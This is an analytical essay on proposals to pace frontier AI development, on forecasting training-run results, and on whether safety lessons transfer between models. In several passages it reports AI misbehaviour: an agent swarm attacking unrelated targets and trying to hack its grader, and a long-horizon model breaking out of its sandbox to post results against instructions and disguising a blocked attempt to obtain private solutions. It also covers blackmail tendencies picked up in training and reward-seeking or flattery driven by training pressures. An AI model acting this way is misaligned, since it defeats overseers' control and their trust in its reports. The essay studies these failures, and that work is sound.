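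Nobody has said what a sufficient theory would look like, either. It might be a mathematical proof that a system will never resist correction, a way to read a model's aims from its weights, or just a long run of correct forecasts. These would take very different amounts of time. Without a standard, a government asked to enforce "wait until we understand" could not say what it was waiting for or when the wait should end.

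MIRI's response answers the first objection. It does not propose working from theory alone, and says that "science builds on itself". A company that stops building stronger models can still experiment on the ones it has, and there is much about them that nobody can explain. The response also says that there are other paths besides never building superintelligence and building it as quickly as possible.

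The answer to the second objection is less complete. If the builder must prove that a system is safe, the lack of an agreed standard is the builder's problem, because nobody can prove safety without knowing what would count as proof. That is a coherent reason not to build a system that might kill everyone. However, it does not help decide when to start again, and the author does not estimate how long the wait would be.

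A series of correct forecasts looks like the most practical standard for resuming larger training runs. Researchers might predict how each new model would misbehave before training it, and scale up once they had been right several times. As with Yudkowsky's investor, success with weaker models is reassuring about stronger ones only if there is a reason to expect the same theory to hold. But forecasts based on an understanding of how a model works would be much better evidence than the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far.

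### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control the systems. They also said that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

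The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown, so a person could sign without believing it was time for one. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, makes the same distinction more favourably, and says the signers wanted to prepare ways of coordinating later.

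The signers include Jakub Pachocki, who is confident that OpenAI's methods will keep working, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Their support for pacing fits their confidence in the methods. If more resources reliably give more capable models, and those models can speed up work on their successors, there may be little time left to learn how to control them. Stephanie Chan, another signer, gave a different reason. She said the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, no matter how often she updated her predictions.

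### What changed Amodei's mind

Two months later, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He did not think so in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. He still says a pause "made little sense back then", because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?"

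The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Amodei writes that studying the dangers of advanced AI in them was like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If researchers had an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and used it for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

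Two developments persuaded Amodei that the time had come. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, he says, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. In the second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The swarm did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned one could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

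His objection to the 2023 pause depends on how the time would have been used. If researchers can learn about dangerous AI only by studying models with early forms of the dangerous abilities, a pause before such models existed would have wasted the time. But he also says society needs time for public deliberation, and legislatures could have used some in 2023. Researchers could also have developed methods for looking inside smaller networks. Because some of the preparation he wants now did not require capable models, his account is better at explaining why pacing became more useful than why a pause would have been useless.

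Like OpenAI's argument, the "gold mine" argument requires that lessons from current models hold for stronger ones. Amodei and OpenAI agree that people learn about AI mainly by examining real systems. Amodei adds that this takes time, and that a developer may need to study its current model for longer before building the next.

He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and giving outside evaluators time to confirm it. He does not mean halting training. He proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

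1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check training processes as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

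Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei considers it the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

### The waiting period and the delayed training run

Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast recursive self-improvement could proceed, and the government could block training or releases that presented an unacceptable risk.

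Amodei remained opposed to a general stop, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he wrote. This is quite close to MIRI's conditional, but Anthropic continues unless it comes to believe that safety is impossible, while MIRI's author wants companies to wait until they have shown that safety is possible.

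The speed limit is the most concrete proposal. Companies can now use a new model as soon as it is finished to write code and run experiments for the next one. If the new model is much better at this work, the next one arrives sooner and may be better still. Amodei would require a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen, before a company could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future ones. He wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He does not object to companies using AI for routine jobs such as filtering data, which they have done for years.

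Amodei's waiting period concerns one internal use of a model and would not in itself stop the company from selling that model to the public. A developer could therefore pace its research and still release models quickly, or keep a model from the public while using it heavily to build the next one. Someone worried mainly about runaway progress would care most about the internal use, while someone worried about criminals would care more about the public release.

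Anthropic adopted a shorter wait "as an experiment". For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei described this as a small first step. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models while its safety and security measures caught up.

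Anthropic had also delayed pre-training its next model by "at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei says it did so mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay hurt Anthropic much. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had perhaps just finished pre-training a group of models and would have moved to later-stage training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false pause. The essay also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, as Lotz notes, so the company had new shareholders watching both its caution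 and its growth. Embedded evaluators with access to the original training schedule could settle the question.

OpenAI moved in the same direction that day. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. This puts more of the burden of proof on laboratories than OpenAI's 2025 document did, although a company can support a shared limit without accepting one that binds it alone.

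### The objection that this is far too little

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay but thought its measures would cause little delay. Lifland estimated the effect with a model of how AI research speeds itself up. In that model, a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

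In his model, postponing the training run matters even less, delaying dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A six-week postponement can have so small an effect because Anthropic did not stop the rest of its research. Its staff can use the time to find better methods, which will benefit the run that starts in January. All these figures are medians of wide distributions, and they depend on his assumptions about self-accelerating research, which nobody has yet been able to check against a full example.

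Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing the race.

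Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about which limits to use. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. Officials applying Amodei's rule would have to judge whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland says contested judgments are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. A cap would be cruder, but officials could enforce it by counting chips. They would not need to understand the models, which is an advantage when the reason for slowing down is that nobody understands them well.

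The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much angrier. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to about 50 when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that AI would need six more generations to get beyond Anthropic's control, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. Anthropic would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months.

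Slowing down in fog helps if the driver can then see the edge in time to brake, and Amodei thinks researchers can use the extra time to see further. Häggström's analogy leaves out that possibility. But it does show that no reduction in speed is certain to be enough when nobody knows where the edge is, which the word "pacing" can obscure. Stopping would not lift the fog by itself, so researchers would have to keep working on safety.

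Häggström also thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors carry on. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley explains why Anthropic might disagree. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60 per cent if a less careful company does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely.

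This calculation leaves out how stopping would affect everyone else. Suppose the chance of a good outcome would rise to 95 per cent if all the companies stopped. Stopping alone would then be the better choice for Anthropic if it had more than a 57 per cent chance of getting the others to stop too. The dispute over stopping alone is therefore largely about how competitors and governments would respond, and also about whether Anthropic is so much more careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". He points out that by trying to lead, the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices.

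### The objection that it is a way to shut out competitors

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now helps lead the president's council on science and technology, attacks pacing from the other side. After the first essay, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to what they wanted in return. He thought an antitrust waiver would let them "form a cartel", and that product liability and market pressure already disciplined them well enough without a government approval system.

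He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would get the government to write rules that suit them. VandeHei and Allen quote him saying that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The worry about fixed costs is reasonable. A $10 million audit would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. How far this worry applies to Amodei's plan depends on the definition of a frontier company. His proposals are for frontier companies and their most capable models, so a firm adapting a small model to read invoices might be exempt. But the rules would apply in full to a start-up trying to compete with Anthropic, which is the kind of competitor Anthropic would most like to be rid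 of.

Liability is a weaker substitute for pacing than Sacks suggests. It makes companies careful when a court can identify the harm, trace it to the product and make the company pay. Courts can do this when a faulty program loses a customer's records, but not after a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth or leaves no working courts. Passages that Mowshowitz quotes from Amodei's essay show that Amodei wants to keep existing liability in full and add regulation to it. That counts somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture, since a company writing rules for its own benefit would usually ask for protection from lawsuits in exchange.

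Dave Karpf shares the suspicion of Amodei's motives, but he wants somebody outside the industry to set the pace, while Sacks would leave the companies to decide for themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that regulation could change companies' incentives. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down, and the leader tends to stay in front if everyone slows down together.

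### How long understanding would take

Amodei's "year or two" is the shortest estimate of the time needed, and it is hard to get from the measures he proposes. If six more generations are coming and all progress stops during each wait, as Häggström assumed for the sake of argument, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about what Amodei wants. But people and older models would keep working during the waits, and Lifland's model gives a delay of only two to five months. Most of the year or two would have to come from the power to block training, or from agreements that do not exist yet.

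China makes the problem harder. Amodei says that models from leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown of a year or two by American companies alone would use up that lead, unless export controls on chips widened it. His estimate therefore seems to require either an agreement with China or considerable success in holding China back. Lifland's "many years" plainly requires an agreement, so he would make negotiating one the first priority.

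Sacks does not think companies should have to wait for understanding to catch up, so he does not need an estimate. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". His reliance on courts and markets makes sense if AI's failures stay small enough for people to survive them, notice them and seek compensation. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on much the same assumption.

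Neither Amodei nor Lifland derives his figure from a measured rate of progress in safety research, so both figures are judgments. The path to AGI also affects how much of the time would have to come from a deliberate slowdown. Sutskever expected his superintelligent learner to take 5 to 20 years because he thought an essential idea was missing. If he is right, researchers may get several of Lifland's years without any agreement to slow down, though the models they study during those years would lack whatever the missing idea will add.

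## How well the results of the next training run can be predicted

OpenAI's argument for releasing models step by step is sound only if small increases in capability bring small surprises, and MIRI and Mowshowitz doubt that they will. Researchers have been forecasting the results of training runs for several years, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened.

Developers can predict some results of a training run more accurately than others. The loss, a model's average error in predicting text, is the easiest to predict. Benchmark scores, such as the share of a fixed set of programming problems that a model solves, are harder. New abilities and tendencies are harder still. Abilities are things the model can do if asked, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, while tendencies are things it does unasked, such as cheating on a task that is too difficult for it. A developer could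 predict the loss accurately and still not know whether its next model will cheat.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's best-known forecasts. Shortly after the training run began, the team predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code, which was not in the training data. They used a curve much like the one from Hoffmann and colleagues, but with compute as the only input, and fitted it to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

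OpenAI also tried to forecast how well GPT-4 would write programs. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a computer can mark, and the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself:

$$-\text{mean}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right]=\alpha\,C^{-k}$$

$C$ is the training compute, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the small models. Suppose, as an invented example, that every tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. For a problem that a small model solves 1 per cent of the time, the left-hand side is 4.6. Ten times the compute brings that down to 2.3, which is a pass rate of 10 per cent. The next two tenfold increases give 32 and 56 per cent. Judged by its pass rate, the model goes from nearly useless to fairly good, even though the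 quantity being forecast halves at every step.

The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because it uses the logarithm of their success rate, which is undefined at zero. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the group the report shows in detail and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The method doesn't cover the case that matters most for safety, where none of the small models can do the task.

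The report also includes a trend that reversed. In a task called "hindsight neglect", a model is given the odds of a bet and its result, and has to say whether the bet was sensible. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the bet by its outcome. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, whereas extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further decline.

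### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A year before GPT-4, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this mixture in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Their clearest example was three-digit addition by models of the GPT-3 family. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent. The loss fell smoothly as the models grew, and OpenAI could not have predicted from it that the largest model would be able to add.

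Wei and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare such jumps to water freezing at a certain temperature.

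Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. If the correct sum is 578, for example, an answer of 579 gets the same mark as an answer of 2. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many tokens needed changing to correct each answer, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also gave the small models many more questions and found that these models got a few exactly right, which the earlier tests had been too short to detect.

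Suppose that a task has ten steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that the model succeeds at each step independently with probability $p$. The model then completes the whole task with probability $p^{10}$. If $p$ rises from 0.8 to 0.95, that probability rises from about 11 per cent to about 60 per cent.

| Success at each step | Whole task, one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
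| 0.60 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 0.70 | 3% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 60% | over 99.9% |

A developer who measures only finished tasks sees almost no progress until $p$ passes about 0.7, and then a rapid rise, although measuring single steps would show that the skill had been improving for a long time. As with LeCun's formula for long answers, a model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than this calculation suggests.

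Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore right that sudden jumps need not mean sudden changes inside the model. But the harsh scoring rule often applies in the real world too. A customer who asks for working accounting software has no use for nine-tenths of it, and a hacker gets nothing if the AI model fails at the last of ten steps. When the model gets slightly better at every step, a task that hardly ever succeeded can become one that usually does.

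The hacker may find this out before the developer, as the last column of the table suggests. At $p=0.8$, a model scores 11 per cent on a test that allows one attempt at each task, which may look reassuring. Someone who can make ten attempts at a task, and can tell when one has worked, succeeds about two times in three. In practice the advantage is probably smaller, because a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason.

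The success rate on each step, $p$, changes smoothly, which makes it useful for forecasting, but small errors in predicting it compound over the whole task. If a developer predicts that $p$ will be 0.90, give or take 0.03, the chance of completing a ten-step task is anywhere from 25 to 48 per cent. Somebody also has to think of measuring the steps. Schaeffer and colleagues knew which ability to look for because people had already noticed it.

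Better scoring does not remove every jump. Wei and colleagues had pointed out that a lack of partial credit could not explain why some multiple-choice scores stayed at chance and then rose. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks where models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even under smooth scoring rules. It is hard to predict such a rise from earlier results that are all at chance.

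### From the loss to a benchmark score

Developers now often forecast benchmark scores in two stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's version. Meta first used small models to predict how much probability a larger model would assign to the correct answers, then fitted a second curve linking that probability to the share of questions a model gets right. On a set of school science questions, Meta extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated its largest model's score.

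Meta needed its older Llama 2 models for the second curve, though, because small models alone would not have shown where scores begin to rise. This works for school science, but no older model can supply the second curve for an ability that no existing model has.

Other researchers have had less success with the approach. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed earlier results and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on different text, could make a predictable task unpredictable. Companies have more data and presumably predict better, but they choose which successes to publish.

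Experts who forecast by judgment have also missed large changes. The mathematician Terence Tao expected FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues recount that previous models had solved 2 per cent of the problems when OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 per cent. They present this as an unpredictable effect of scale, but the surprise probably owed at least as much to a new method as to the amount of compute, because o3 was a reasoning model and nobody yet had a long series of reasoning models to extrapolate from.

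Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives better evidence for this. Epoch, a research group, fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date. Epoch then checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

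Someone extrapolating in early 2024 would have predicted results well for a few months and then badly. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not trained for. Most of the evidence for the acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

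### METR's time horizons

Forecasters can use the time horizon to predict what models will be able to do at work, rather than in an exam. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times people with relevant skills on a collection of mostly software tasks. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. This does not mean that the model works for five hours or can do everything a person does in an afternoon.

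METR's original figures, from March 2025, showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

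A smooth trend like this can be extended in more than one way. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released two months earlier, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The same page gives three estimates of the doubling time, depending on how far back the trend goes, and each leads to a different forecast for a year after the model's release.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
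|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 90 hours |

METR's figure of 27 hours falls between the two lower forecasts, though the harder tasks may have lowered the figure. Depending on the starting year, a forecaster using the best public data could have predicted anything from about 30 per cent below METR's figure to more than three times that figure, with no strong reason to prefer one year to another.

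The starting point was uncertain too. METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR changed some of the tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, because every one could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another.

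The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but needs much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons in earlier years may have come from models crossing this range.

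*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the difficulty applies to every measure of AI capability. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has a unit of capability like that. People can still use benchmarks to tell which of two models is better, but it is much harder to justify saying that one improvement is twice as large as another, or that one is a "jump" and another a "small step".

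Models are getting harder to measure as they improve. METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and those now take people days. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, and a much better model might come out before they finished. METR has also added tasks that require judgment and have no automatic check. In one, models design new tests of AI and METR's researchers grade the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs clearly useful, and that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

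In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI does in real work. He compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that the extrapolated trend implies a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

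Some of this gap probably comes from Naam's conversion. METR's own figure for public models in November was 27 hours at 50 per cent reliability, so at 80 per cent it would have been a good deal shorter. Some real requests are also impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of them are, no model can reach 80 per cent, however short the tasks are. But these two problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so a developer who treats a forecast horizon as a forecast of useful work will tend to expect too much.

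### Models above the trend

Companies have much better information for forecasting than outsiders do, because they can see their own small training runs and unreleased models. Google DeepMind, for example, attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score on its internal capability index to more compute and organisational investment. A company decides both in advance, so Google DeepMind might have foreseen a good result, but it has not published a forecast made before the run.

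The apparent size of the improvement in Gemini 4 Argon depended on which earlier model people compared it with. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from an independent tester, gave the model 53 points on the tester's own index. Google's previous model above the small, cheap Flash class, more than seven months older, had 30 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 41. Customers who had used only the larger models therefore saw a rise of 23 points at once, while those who had kept up with the Flash models saw a rise of 12. This supports OpenAI's view that frequent releases make each step smaller, at least for the people who use them.

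The other well-documented surprise of 2026 was how much AI progress accelerated at Anthropic. METR's staff, who saw a great deal of confidential data, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

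Anthropic showed METR data that included forecasts of a future model's scores, so the company evidently predicts its next model in some detail. Outsiders cannot tell how accurate these predictions are, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. If companies published such forecasts before each run, perhaps in sealed form, and the results afterwards, there would be far better data on how predictable training runs are.

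### Predicting tendencies

Developers have nothing like a scaling law for predicting whether their next model will flatter users or cheat. They often don't know which behaviour they are encouraging, even though they choose the training data and the scoring.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, describe a case at Google DeepMind in which developers trained a Gemini model on answers written by another model, its "teacher". The Gemini model picked up some odd traits, including confusion about the date and a readiness to commit blackmail in a highly contrived test. Deleting the examples that showed the trait worked surprisingly badly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the blackmail and the date confusion, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the remaining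 data passed on the traits.

Some researchers hope to find a theory of reinforcement learning. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They want to replace verbal arguments about whether training encourages, say, deception with quantities that people can measure and compare.

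The general idea resembles natural selection, which a toy calculation (not the framework's own formula) can illustrate. Suppose a model flatters its grader in 10 per cent of its attempts, and those attempts score 0.6 on average while the rest score 0.5. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their scores, the odds of flattery rise by a fifth every round. The model flatters in 41 per cent of its attempts after 10 rounds and in 81 per cent after 20. The tendency would look new to a developer who examined only the finished model, although it grew from a small score advantage that was measurable throughout training.

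The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, training on a wider range of tasks will favour strategies that work across all of them. If 1,000 training attempts are all at one game, a trick that works only in that game can be rewarded 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly across 100 games, each game's trick can be rewarded only ten times, while a general strategy such as "work out what the grader scores highly and do that" can still be rewarded 1,000 times. Companies have been widening the range of their training tasks to make models more general, so they may be encouraging reward-seeking without meaning to. But honestly trying to do what the user asked is also a general strategy, and variety alone does not determine which of the two a model learns.

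Van der Weij and colleagues report that measurements from several training set-ups and from models of different sizes fit the framework. That is a good start, but the work is only days old, and no developer has yet used it to publish a forecast of a leading model's traits. To make such a forecast, a developer would have to know which trait to look for, how often it already occurs and how strongly training rewards it, so the framework would not help predict a trait that nobody has thought of.

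Earlier results on reward-seeking are mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, which would fit the prediction about variety. Or the effect may depend on details of o3's training that outsiders don't know. A good theory would let researchers tell which explanation is right before running the next experiment.

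### How much surprise to plan for

A company scaling up a method it has used before can expect its forecasts of the loss to be nearly right, but it should allow for much larger errors in its forecasts of broad capability. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model released six months after the last one will have a horizon about three times as long. If a change of method made the trend twice as steep, as the change to reasoning models did on several measures, the horizon would be ten times as long. Under a sensible release policy, the company would expect the threefold increase and have safeguards ready for the tenfold one. Where a rule depends on an absolute level, such as a week of skilled work, the company also has to allow for measurement error. With an error of the size ErnestScribbler describes, the true value behind METR's estimate of 27 hours could be 12 or 62 hours.

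A 10 per cent success rate is already high for a dangerous ability. A model that completes a ten-step attack 11 per cent of the time needs only a moderate improvement at each step to complete it most of the time, and an attacker who can keep trying may not need any improvement. The developer should therefore have its protections working by the time a model first succeeds occasionally. It can get earlier warning by scoring each step separately and giving the model many attempts. Kolt and colleagues similarly think governments need the capacity to act early, because it may be too late to contain an ability by the time everyone understands it.

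None of these margins covers tendencies, because nobody yet knows how wide such a margin should be. A developer has to test a new model to learn what it is inclined to do, both during and after training, and before staff give it much freedom. If the developer has also changed the training method, it has little reason to assume the old margins still apply, and a smaller first release would be wise even if every benchmark score matched the forecast.

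## Whether safety lessons from one model hold for the next

Developers who release models step by step expect what they learn from each model to help with the next. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of how their models had misbehaved. The accounts cover several models, so they are good evidence of how far lessons from one model apply to later ones.

### A model built for very long tasks

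OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past the restriction.

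In one case, staff told the model to share its results from a public benchmark only on Slack, the company's internal chat system. The benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and disguised what it was doing after a security check blocked it.

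OpenAI's evaluations had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks the whole task, because a series of acceptable steps can together produce an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

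OpenAI says the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is a reasonable conclusion, because a few people used the model under supervision, noticed a problem, and fixed it before anyone else had access. OpenAI also found that when the model improved on tests based on real incidents, it behaved more safely in actual use.

A sceptic would say that OpenAI's tests had worked for models that gave up easily but failed on a more persistent one. The new tests also cover only the failures that staff noticed. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that people found out about the escapes because the models were mostly escaping to report that they had finished a task. If a model also escaped for some other reason, OpenAI might not know.

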